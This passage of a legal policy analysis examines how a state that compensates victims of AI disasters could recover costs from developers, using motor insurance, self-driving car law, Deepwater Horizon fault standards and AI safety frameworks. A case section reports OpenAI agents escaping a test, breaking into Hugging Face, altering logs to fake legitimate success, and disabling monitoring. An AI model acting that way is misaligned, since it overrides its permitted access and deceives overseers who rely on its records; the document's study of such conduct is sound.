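These shares are only a rough guide to how much a driver repays, because much of the money recovered in one year relates to payments from earlier years. The 2024 recoveries also include money from the bureau's foreign counterparts, which cover accidents that foreign vehicles cause in Britain, so uninsured drivers repaid less than 3.9 percent.

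But the bureau has nobody to pursue in most hit-and-run cases, which made up 14,712 of its 22,918 new claims in 2024. The accounts do not split payments between hit-and-run and uninsured claims. If the two cost the same on average, the £17.8 million would be about 11 percent of what the bureau paid for uninsured drivers, whom it could usually name. Even on that more generous measure, it would lose almost nine-tenths of the money.

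The bureau seems to rely on measures other than recovery to discourage uninsured driving. Its 2026 plan concentrates on education, police enforcement and better data, and the bureau wants the government to raise the £300 penalty to £1,200, about twice the average premium. An uninsured driver is much more likely to be able to pay £1,200 than a £2 million injury claim.

### The 2018 act on self-driving cars

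The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* is the nearest existing model for AI because it covers software that can injure people while no human is in control. Part 1 makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The person in the driver's seat can also claim for their own injuries, which ordinary liability insurance would not cover. If the vehicle is uninsured because its owner is a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, that body is liable instead.

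The victim does not have to prove that a human driver was negligent. According to *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, she must still prove that the vehicle was at fault. But the act refers only to an accident "caused by" the vehicle and does not define fault for a machine. A court might compare the vehicle with a careful human driver, or ask only whether its movements led to the crash. A drafter who copied this wording for AI should specify which test applies, because victims of an AI disaster could rarely explain what a system should have done.

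Section 5 of *Automated vehicles* lets the insurer claim from anyone else who is liable to the victim, once a judgment, arbitration award or settlement has fixed what the insurer owes. That person is "under the same liability" to the insurer as to the victim. The insurer appears to have two years to sue from the date the amount is fixed, so a long dispute with the victim does not use up its time to sue, whereas it could under ordinary subrogation.

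In other respects section 5 works much like subrogation, so the insurer's claim is no stronger than the cyclist's. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills notes in *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* that the insurer's claim depends on existing common law and product liability law.

An insurer that recovers more than it paid must give the difference to the victim, as the minister John Hayes explained in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2017). If the insurer had settled the cyclist's £2 million claim for £1.8 million and then recovered the full £2 million from the manufacturer, it would owe her another £200,000. Another rule prevents double payment, so if the manufacturer had already paid her £300,000, the insurer could not claim that part again.

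Under section 4, the policy can require an insured person to repay the insurer if an accident results directly from a software change the policy prohibits or from a failure to install a safety-critical update. For updates, the insured person must have known, or reasonably ought to have known, that the update was safety-critical. The act defines an update as safety-critical if it would be unsafe to use the vehicle without it. Someone covered by another person's policy has to repay for a prohibited change only if they knew the policy prohibited it.

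The policy can also refuse to pay for that person's own injuries. The act therefore lets insurers exclude the wrongdoer's losses, while they pay for everyone else's and recover the money from the wrongdoer. The same arrangement would suit AI well. If a power company switched off a required safeguard, it could lose compensation for its own equipment, while the state would still pay the hospitals that lost power and then claim the money from the company.

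### The cyclist and the self-driving car

Now suppose the woman's car was driving itself when it hit the cyclist. The cyclist's claim is again worth £2 million, and the insurer pays her in full. The manufacturer can afford any judgment, while the woman has £40,000.

| Cause of the crash | Who owes the insurer | What the insurer collects | What the insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect the manufacturer should have found | The manufacturer | £2 million | Nothing |
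| An update the owner knew was safety-critical and ignored | The owner, if the policy says so | £40,000 | £1.96 million |
| A defect nobody could have discovered | Probably nobody | Nothing | £2 million |

These figures leave out legal costs and assume that the cyclist was not at fault. If a court found her 25 percent responsible, the insurer would pay only £1.5 million and could recover no more than that from the manufacturer.

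The last row of the table is the most troubling for AI. British product liability law gives a manufacturer a defense if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow it to discover the defect. AI developers often cannot predict how a system will behave in a new situation, so they would have good reason to try this defense. An AI statute modeled on section 5 could leave the state paying for the failures that developers understand least, unless it removed the defense or gave the state a separate right of recovery.

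Even when a defect is discoverable, the insurer has to prove it with data that the manufacturer controls. In the 2026 plan, MIB says it will work with insurers and manufacturers to make sure investigators can establish what happened in a crash and whether the human or the vehicle was in control. A record of a car's speed and braking may be enough to explain a collision, but after an AI disaster the state would need far more evidence to show which training decision made a model behave dangerously.

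The act's choice of first payer also fits some AI disasters better than others. If a hospital used an AI system that harmed patients, the hospital's insurer could pay them and then claim from the developer. But if criminals used a stolen model to attack a power grid, there would be no insured business responsible for the harm, so victims would need the state or an industry fund to pay.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

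The 2024 act keeps the 2018 rules on insurance but changes which vehicles they cover. Under the 2018 act, the transport secretary lists the vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The 2024 act replaces this list with a system of authorization. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports in *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* that the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended applying the liability rules to any vehicle with authorized self-driving features. The rules would then cover, for example, a car that can drive itself only on motorways, while it is driving itself.

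Each authorized vehicle must have a company responsible for the way it drives, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. The act appears to require that company to be in good financial standing, and to make it a crime to mislead the regulator or withhold safety information from it. These rules would help an insurer with a section 5 claim, because it would know which company to investigate and that company would be more likely to have the money to pay. An AI licensing law could include the same requirements.

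The main authorization scheme is probably not yet in force. In 2025 the government planned to start it in the second half of 2027, with earlier pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The commencement regulations need checking for later changes. The transport secretary also appears never to have listed a vehicle under the 2018 act, so insurers have probably not used section 5 yet. The section is a useful piece of drafting, but there is no evidence of how well it works.

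Section 5 gives a right of recovery to insurers and vehicle owners, but not to the bureau. In its plan, the bureau asks the government to ensure that victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles are compensated, and to let it recover the cost from the manufacturer when the vehicle is to blame. Otherwise, it argues, motorists who pay their premiums will pay for failed technology. A state compensation fund for AI would face the same problem if the legislature gave a right of recovery only to private insurers.

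### Pay and recover in India

Indian courts use the phrase "pay and recover" for a similar rule in motor cases. A tribunal orders the insurer to compensate the victim even though the vehicle's owner has broken the terms of the policy, and lets the insurer recover the money from the owner.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of India's *National Insurance Co. Ltd. v. Swaran Singh And Ors* (2004), which decided a large group of petitions about driving licenses. The court held that, to escape liability, an insurer must prove both that the policy was breached and that the breach contributed to the accident. An invalid license was not enough on its own, and insurers had to pay for drivers with learner's licenses.

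Requiring a causal link would be useful for AI. A developer might file a safety report late and then have its model stolen for unrelated reasons. It would be unfair to make the developer repay billions of dollars because of the late report.

*Swaran Singh* also appears to let the tribunal decide what the owner owes the insurer in the same case. Officials can then collect the debt like unpaid land tax, so the insurer doesn't need a new lawsuit. An AI tribunal could have the same power, provided it paid the victims before it heard the state's claim against the developer.

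The courts still apply the doctrine to new kinds of breach. StudyCafe's *SC Reaffirms “Pay and Recover” Principle* describes a recent Supreme Court ruling about a vehicle carrying too many passengers. The High Court had released the insurer completely. The Supreme Court ordered the insurer to pay and then recover the money from the owner, because the policy was valid and the claimant should not go without a remedy. In a case reported by LatestLaws, an insurer objected to the doctrine because the vehicle had no permit, although a 2018 Supreme Court decision had already applied it.

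The doctrine does not make every policy cover every victim. According to Supreme Today, the Supreme Court dismissed a petition in a case over the death of a man traveling as a paying passenger in a goods vehicle. He seems not to have been covered at all, which is different from a breach of a policy that would otherwise have covered him. An AI scheme would need to make the same distinction. It could pay victims when a licensed developer broke its conditions, but it would need a separate fund for victims of a developer with no license or insurance.

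The doctrine also doesn't prevent long disputes. Maheshwari & Co.'s *National Insurance Company Limited v. Sunita Devi & Ors* describes a truck crash that killed a 36-year-old computer engineer in August 2005. A tribunal awarded his family 823,000 rupees. The insurer denied liability, arguing that the policy was no longer in force. The Supreme Court decided the case in August 2025, almost twenty years after the crash.

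### Millions of small crashes and one disaster

Motor insurers pay for many separate accidents. The Association of British Insurers' *£11.9 billion paid out in 2025 to support motorists* reports about 2.5 million claims that year. Insurance Age's *Motor insurance payouts hit record £3.2bn in Q2* (2026) gives an average of £4,900 per claim for that quarter. One crash rarely makes another more likely, so insurers can predict the yearly total well and set premiums to match. If they recover almost nothing from the drivers at fault, they can cover the shortfall by raising everyone's premium slightly.

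A $100 billion AI disaster would cost roughly six times as much as all British motor claims in 2025. No insurer could predict its timing or spread the cost over millions of similar losses. A single flaw could also cause failures in thousands of places at once.

The bureau already treats one kind of large loss, terrorist attacks using vehicles, differently. It has compensated victims of these attacks since 2019, and it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the risk. This reinsurance cost £8.4 million in 2024. The largest AI disasters are too big for it to cover.

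The bureau can also call on its members for more money if claims exceed its levy. At the end of 2024 it could have demanded another £2.7 billion from them within a year, and it thought the risk of not receiving the money was very low. If one insurer fails, the others can pay its share. But a fund for frontier AI would have only a few large members, and the one that caused the disaster might be bankrupt. The others might also have lost much of their value if investors feared that their models had the same flaw.

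The motor system is possible because the law requires drivers to buy private insurance. A solvent company is therefore usually ready to pay, and its staff handle similar claims every day. The insurer has already collected a premium for most of the risk, and recourse brings in only a little more. A state that simply promised to pay for AI disasters would have no premium income and no experience of such claims.

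The bureau's recovery figures are also a poor guide to what a state would recover from an AI developer, because most uninsured drivers are individuals with little money. A driver may have only a monthly wage to cover an injured cyclist's lifelong care, while a large AI developer could have billions of dollars to pay claims.

But a driver with £40,000 has little reason to spend years in court, while a company facing a $50 billion claim would hire the best lawyers it could find. Section 5 claims against car manufacturers would be a closer guide than claims against drivers, because both sides are companies and the evidence is technical. Even so, a single claim would usually be for thousands or millions of pounds, which a large manufacturer could pay without risking its survival.

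## Negligence, gross negligence and willful misconduct as grounds for recovery

A British motor insurer can recover from an uninsured driver by showing that the policy did not cover him. The swine flu act, the German atomic energy act and the supplementary nuclear convention mostly make recovery depend on fault instead, and an AI law would probably do the same. The fault trigger is the conduct the state has to prove. From the widest trigger to the narrowest, a legislature can allow recovery without fault or require negligence, gross negligence, recklessness, willful misconduct or intent to harm. A narrower trigger protects developers better but leaves taxpayers with more of the cost.

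### Recovery without fault

If recovery does not require fault, the state only has to prove that the developer's model caused a loss the scheme covers. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, takes this approach to victims' claims. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

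The bill relies on a common law rule about abnormally dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock has to pay for its neighbors' broken windows, however carefully it worked. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category because reasonable care cannot remove the danger and a few companies take the profits. The argument also applies when a state has paid the victims and sues the developer. The state would avoid a dispute over evidence that only the developer holds, and the developer would have to pay even for failures that nobody can explain.

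The developer would contest causation and the size of the disaster instead. If the state's only basis for claiming was that 101 people had died, the developer could escape liability under the bill by disproving its link to two of the deaths. A developer that has published its model's weights is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years, which reintroduces a question much like that of negligence. The bill also switches between the defined term "frontier AI model" and the undefined term "high-capability AI model".

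The bill limits civil penalties to $5 million per violation unless the disaster disrupts critical infrastructure. Because the bill includes no public payer, a state that had compensated victims would have to rely on the victims' claims or get its own right to recover from the developer.

The main objection to recovery without fault is that it turns the government's backstop into a loan to the developer. After a $100 billion disaster, a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe the state as much as a reckless one, and both would go bankrupt. A careful developer would therefore have little reason to pay for the backstop or accept inspections in return. This is a serious problem if the government wants to keep careful developers in business, but it matters much less if the government only wants to pay victims quickly, which a loan still allows.

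A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the developer liable for a fixed first layer of the compensation regardless of fault, and requiring the state to prove fault to recover the rest. The supplementary nuclear convention allows this combination.

### Negligence

Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. The state would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. The developer may dispute that it owed a duty, especially if criminals used the model to harm people who had never dealt with the developer. Congress could settle that point. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a statutory duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

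Courts often judge whether a defendant took enough care by comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it. Suppose a developer could prevent a $100 billion disaster with a delay that costs $200 million. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance without the delay, the expected loss is $1 billion, five times the cost of waiting, and releasing the model looks negligent. At 0.1 percent, the expected loss is only $100 million, and the release looks defensible. In a real case, experts could easily disagree about the probability by more than a factor of ten.

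The developer would probably argue that it followed industry practice, which would help its defense but not settle the matter in American law. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugs had no receiver. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already influence what courts consider reasonable. A developer would have a better defense if it had followed such a standard than if it had ignored it.

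Negligence would cover ordinary mistakes such as a badly configured test network, a late security update or a misread alert. Almost every large disaster involves some such mistake, and it looks more obvious afterwards. In practice, allowing recovery for negligence could therefore come close to allowing it without fault, but with years of litigation added.

### Gross negligence and recklessness

Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care. In 1822 Justice Joseph Story explained that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of jewels there is gross negligence. Likewise, a developer might be merely careless if it left a small translation model on a poorly protected server, but grossly negligent if the model could attack a power grid.

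Courts disagree about whether gross negligence also requires that the wrongdoer was aware of the risk. If it does, gross negligence is much the same as recklessness. The usual American definition of recklessness comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. A reckless person knows, or has reason to know, facts that create a high risk of harm, and either disregards the danger or fails to recognize it when a reasonable person would. The risk must be substantially greater than negligence requires.

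A developer accused of gross negligence would point to the precautions it took, such as testing the model and employing a safety team. If accused of recklessness, it would also argue that its decision-makers did not know the crucial facts. Gross negligence should cover releasing a powerful model without any serious testing. Recklessness fits a developer that continued after its own staff or monitoring tools had found the danger.

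### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven men and began an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The United States sought civil penalties from a BP subsidiary under the Clean Water Act. The maximum was $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or nearly four times as much if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. The judge therefore had to interpret those terms, which a recovery statute might also use.

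BP argued that gross negligence required awareness of the risk and conscious indifference to other people's safety. Judge Carl Barbier rejected this definition in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Both sides agreed that willful misconduct included recklessness. Congress had treated gross negligence as a separate, less serious category, so he concluded that it could not also require recklessness. An appeals court had left the standard unclear, so he applied both definitions and found BP grossly negligent under each.

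His main finding concerned a safety test of whether the cement and steel casing had sealed the well. The crew had to run the test before replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater, because the mud was holding back oil and gas. Don Vidrine, BP's representative in charge on the rig, wrongly decided that the well had passed. About an hour later, Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, told him in effect that the pressure readings were inconsistent with a pass.

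Vidrine and Hafle finished talking at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the rig's main safety valve. At 9:08 the crew paused for a different test, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered them to resume removing the mud. Hafle could have checked the readings on his computer and stopped the work, but he did neither.

Barbier considered both men's conduct reckless and an extreme departure from reasonable care. Repeating the test would have cost very little compared with a blowout. Its results were simple to interpret, because contradictory readings counted as a failure. BP knew the well had been difficult to drill, and it had already made several choices that increased the risk, including skipping another check of the cement. Some of those choices may have been reasonable on their own, but they should have made BP more careful about the test.

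As a second basis for the finding, he held that even if misreading the test was only negligent, BP's series of negligent acts together amounted to gross negligence and willful misconduct. He described three of BP's decisions as driven by profit.

Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to the rig company Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement and helped monitor the well. Transocean's crew made serious mistakes, but mostly in the few minutes after BP had created the emergency. If an AI recovery statute divided liability the same way, a developer with 67 percent of the fault for a $100 billion disaster would owe $67 billion.

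Halliburton had also destroyed computer simulations after the accident. Barbier called its conduct over the cement egregious but assigned it no fault for that conduct, because he found that the defective cement mixture had not caused the blowout. An AI developer that destroyed evidence could similarly escape a fault claim unless the law attached a separate consequence to the destruction.

The judge refused BP's request to amend the findings or hold a new trial (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). BP settled with the government in 2015, apparently before an appeals court had ruled on the judge's definition of gross negligence. Other courts may still require that a defendant was aware of the risk for gross negligence, so an AI law should include its own definition.

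### Willful misconduct and intent to harm

Definitions of willful misconduct vary widely. In the Deepwater Horizon case, the government's definition covered an intentional act by someone who knew it would probably cause injury or who recklessly disregarded its consequences. Vidrine's and Hafle's conduct met this definition, although neither wanted to hurt anyone.

The PREP Act, a US law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from lawsuits, is much stricter. Its only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Under the U.S. Code, the defendant must have acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose" and known there was no legal or factual justification. The defendant must also have disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Under the act, this standard appears to be higher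 than any form of negligence or recklessness.

The plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. According to Trial Magazine, courts also cannot find willful misconduct by a manufacturer in activities covered by federal drug law unless the government has brought an enforcement action that ended in a penalty. Under pay-and-recover, the state could bring that action itself, but a regulator that had approved a model's release might be reluctant to accuse its developer.

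An AI developer could almost always defeat a claim under the PREP Act definition. If it had released a dangerous model to beat a competitor, it would argue that its purpose was to make money, which is lawful. If a legislature copied this definition into a pay-and-recover law, the government could almost never recover what it had paid victims.

Without a contract, the Paris Convention allows recovery only from an individual who intended harm, which is an even narrower condition. It would cover an employee who sabotaged a model, but a developer would rarely intend a disaster, so the state's payment would be close to an unconditional subsidy if recovery required intent.

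### Whose conduct counts as the company's

A company can act only through people, so courts also need rules for deciding whose fault to attribute to it. Barbier applied several such rules to the same conduct by Vidrine and Hafle and reached opposite results.

| Type of claim | Whose conduct counts | Result for BP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | Any employee | Higher penalty available |
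| Maritime punitive damages, Ninth Circuit | An employee in a managerial role | Would be liable |
| Maritime punitive damages, First Circuit | A manager, if the company is also partly to blame | Would be liable |
| Maritime punitive damages, Fifth Circuit | A policy-making official, or staff carrying out company policy | Not liable |

The Fifth Circuit's rule bound Barbier on punitive damages, but he had doubts about it. He reasoned that someone at BP had to interpret the test, and that person's rank "should have little legal significance". Congress had taken a similar view of oil spill penalties in 1990, when it removed a requirement that the misconduct be within the owner's "privity and knowledge".

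For AI, a rule that counts only the conduct of senior people, such as the "principal officials" in the defense indemnity, would miss many important decisions. Researchers decide whether a test result is a failure, and engineers on call decide whether to stop an experiment. The rule would also give staff a reason to keep bad news from the chief executive. But if every employee's conduct counts, one junior engineer's recklessness could cost the company billions of dollars. A sensible compromise would count the conduct of anyone to whom the company had entrusted a safety-critical decision.

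It is also possible that one team knows a model failed a test while another approves its release without knowing this, and that neither team has been reckless. Barbier's second finding suggests that a court could add up a company's separate mistakes under an objective test of gross negligence. If the trigger requires awareness, the statute should specify whether the company is treated as knowing everything its safety staff know.

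The law should cover parent companies and contractors too. Barbier found BP's subsidiaries liable under maritime law, but not their parent company. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers any company with day-to-day managerial authority over a frontier developer's AI work, so a parent that ran the laboratory could not avoid liability by acting through a subsidiary. The Oil Pollution Act lifts a company's liability cap if its contractor is grossly negligent, and an AI law could lift a developer's cap if an outside testing firm is.

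### Whether an AI system's act can be the developer's misconduct

An AI system is not an employee, so its acts do not automatically count as the company's misconduct. The Future of Life Institute's bill states that a model cannot bear legal responsibility, and it bars developers from using the model's autonomy as a defense. But neither rule makes the model's act willful misconduct by the developer.

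This could create a loophole as AI systems take over human jobs. Suppose BP had used an AI agent to interpret the pressure test and the agent had made the same mistake as Vidrine. The government would have had to prove that BP was grossly negligent in relying on the agent. If the agent usually did better than human engineers, that claim would probably fail, and BP could then have avoided the higher penalty that Vidrine's conduct triggered.

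A statute could close the loophole by comparing the agent's act with what a competent person in the same job would have done. This works for negligence and gross negligence if the statute defines them by conduct alone. Willful misconduct depends on knowledge or purpose, so the court should look at what the developer's staff knew about the system. If an agent's records contained a plan to deceive its supervisors, it would be unfair to attribute that plan to a company where everyone had tried to prevent it. But a company that knew its agents often escaped their test environment, and kept running them without better controls, could be reckless.

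### A release after a failed safety test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps unskilled criminals attack power grids. It then releases the model, and criminals use it to cause a $100 billion disaster. The strictest ground for recovery that the state could prove depends on what happened before the release.

| What happened before the release | Strictest trigger the state could probably satisfy |
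|---|---|
| The model passed every reasonable test | Recovery without fault |
| A researcher overlooked the failed result | Negligence |
| Managers knew of the failure, assumed it was a glitch and did not repeat the test | Gross negligence, perhaps recklessness |
| The chief executive knew an attack was likely and released the model to beat a rival | Willful misconduct, except under the PREP Act definition |
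| An executive wanted the attack to happen | Intent to harm |

The managers in the third row resemble Vidrine and Hafle, but the developer would have better arguments than BP. The pressure test had a clear result, whereas an AI test often produces a score whose meaning is debatable. The developer may also have added safeguards after the failure. Repeating a test might be cheap, but delaying a major release could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

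The failed test must also concern the danger that caused the disaster. Suppose a model failed a test on biological weapons, and criminals then used it to attack a power grid. The failure would show a poor attitude to safety, but would not by itself prove that the developer's fault caused the loss.

A trigger based on actual knowledge also misses developers that never run the test, since they have no failed result to ignore. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima that describes a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI law could discourage developers from avoiding such knowledge by extending the trigger to what they had reason to know, or by treating failure to run a required test as gross negligence.

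### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and no state compensated anyone, but the incident shows what a fault claim might look like when nobody ordered the harmful act. The chronology below comes mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

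| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
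| July 5–6 | Staff added new restrictions, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, which can reinforce such behavior.

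Suppose the same events had cost hospitals $20 billion and the state had paid them. Without a fault requirement, the state would need to prove only causation and loss. It would also have a good argument for negligence, based on the decisions not to stop the test in June and to resume in July. OpenAI could answer that it had shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials and added restrictions before it resumed. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown vulnerability.

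Gross negligence would be much harder to predict. The state would argue that pausing the test would have been a small burden compared with the danger, as repeating the pressure test would have been for BP. But BP's staff ignored a clear failure, while OpenAI's staff responded to the July compromise, though perhaps not adequately. Recklessness would depend heavily on attribution, because the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who missed its importance in July may have been different people. A claim under the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct would almost certainly fail, since OpenAI was running the test to measure how dangerous its models were.

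California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's claim that the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and wants a court to order changes and make it give up related profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's claims are allegations, and the suit does not seek to recover compensation the state has paid to victims. A judgment could still help show what courts expect of developers during testing.

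### Evidence inside the laboratory

The developer holds nearly all the evidence of what it tested, who saw the results and why they went ahead. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI then allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

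OpenAI published a long account and let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behavior. But it asked them to study only July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period leaves out the sightings in May and the decision on June 27, which matter most to a fault claim. OpenAI's report also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

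OpenAI says that some of the outside experts who worked on its response were assisting its lawyers. Legal privilege may also keep their work confidential in court, even if the underlying facts are not.

The AI system may also have tampered with the evidence. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had tried hard to alter the logs of their own actions, to make it look as if they had solved the test problems legitimately. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

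One answer is to shift the burden of proof. American maritime law does this for shipowners who want to limit their liability to the value of the ship. Claimants must prove that negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident. The owner must then prove that the problem was outside its "privity or knowledge", which includes what its managers should have known. In the Deepwater Horizon case, Transocean lost this limit partly because it knew its crews lacked training on equipment that could have sent the gas overboard.

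An AI statute could require the state to show that the model caused the harm and that a serious warning sign, such as a failed test, preceded it. The developer would then have to prove that it responded to the warning with reasonable care. A careful developer should have the records to do so, although a small one might struggle to reconstruct decisions from years earlier. Without the warning-sign requirement, the rule would come close to recovery without fault, because a developer can hardly prove that it made no mistakes.

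A second answer is to require developers to keep records. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout development so that regulators can audit it. They argue that good documentation also protects responsible developers from liability. The law could require AI developers to keep test results, alerts, release approvals and the reasons for overriding a warning. Developers should store the logs where their agents cannot alter them and send regular copies to an outside custodian. Staff might still write less candidly if they expected the state to read every message, so the law should specify which decisions they must record.

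Independent investigators could use legal powers to examine those records and interview staff, without letting the developer choose the dates. They would be most useful if they could start within days of a disaster, before memories faded and logs were deleted. But employees may say less if their answers could cost their employer billions of dollars. US law addresses this problem in transport accidents by generally keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of damages suits, while allowing much of the factual material in. An AI law could do the same, letting the state use the logs and test results in its claim but reserving the investigators' conclusions for preventing future accidents.

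## Breach of the developer's own safety framework as a ground for recovery

To prove gross negligence, a state has to show what a careful developer would have done, and experts can argue about that for years. A recourse statute could instead use a narrower test, based on whether the developer did what it had publicly promised to do. Many leading AI companies have published a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test their models for and describes what they will do if a model has them. California already penalizes large developers that depart from their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

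### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A company usually names a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a threshold for it. The company then tests new models against the threshold and promises particular safeguards for any model that reaches it.

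OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It sets "high" and "critical" thresholds, and a model that reaches "critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI made that judgment itself, based on its own tests and expert assessments.

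Anthropic's policy originally worked in much the same way. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a central place to a separate roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps that structure. Anthropic says whether it has met each goal on the roadmap and then sets new ones. One goal was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and staff finished it in March 2026. It is easy to check whether the company wrote the report, but missing a goal like that would rarely cause a disaster.

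Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They appear to cover both misuse, such as cyberattacks, and models that might resist human control, but anyone drafting a law around the framework should check the current edition.

### The laws that require a framework

The three state laws share most of their wording. Their framework duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risks of using models inside the company. The rules on internal use matter because the Hugging Face intrusion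 began in an internal test.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which the House passed 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois law, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

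| Law | Duty to follow the framework starts | Maximum penalty for a breach | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general |
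| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2, 2025 (fines a year later) | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The EU entries still need to be checked against the AI Act and the code's chapter on safety and security. The act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can voluntarily sign the code to show that they do. Signatories promise to write a safety framework and follow it. If the entries are correct, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, or 3% of its turnover.

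American penalties are tiny by comparison, and legislators have reduced them. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, ten times the present amounts. California's maximum for one violation would be a hundred-thousandth of the loss from a $100 billion disaster.

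These laws leave room for a separate right of recovery. All three preserve remedies under other laws, although New York and Illinois state that theirs create no private right to sue. California excuses a false statement about safety if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. It has no such excuse for breaking the framework, so a developer that does so for sensible reasons still appears to be in violation.

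### Three ways to use a breach against the developer

The state's most modest option is to offer the framework as evidence of negligence, arguing that a careful developer would have run the test that this developer omitted. American courts generally admit a company's internal rules for this purpose but don't treat them as conclusive, partly because companies might otherwise set themselves lower standards. The developer can answer that its framework required more than reasonable care.

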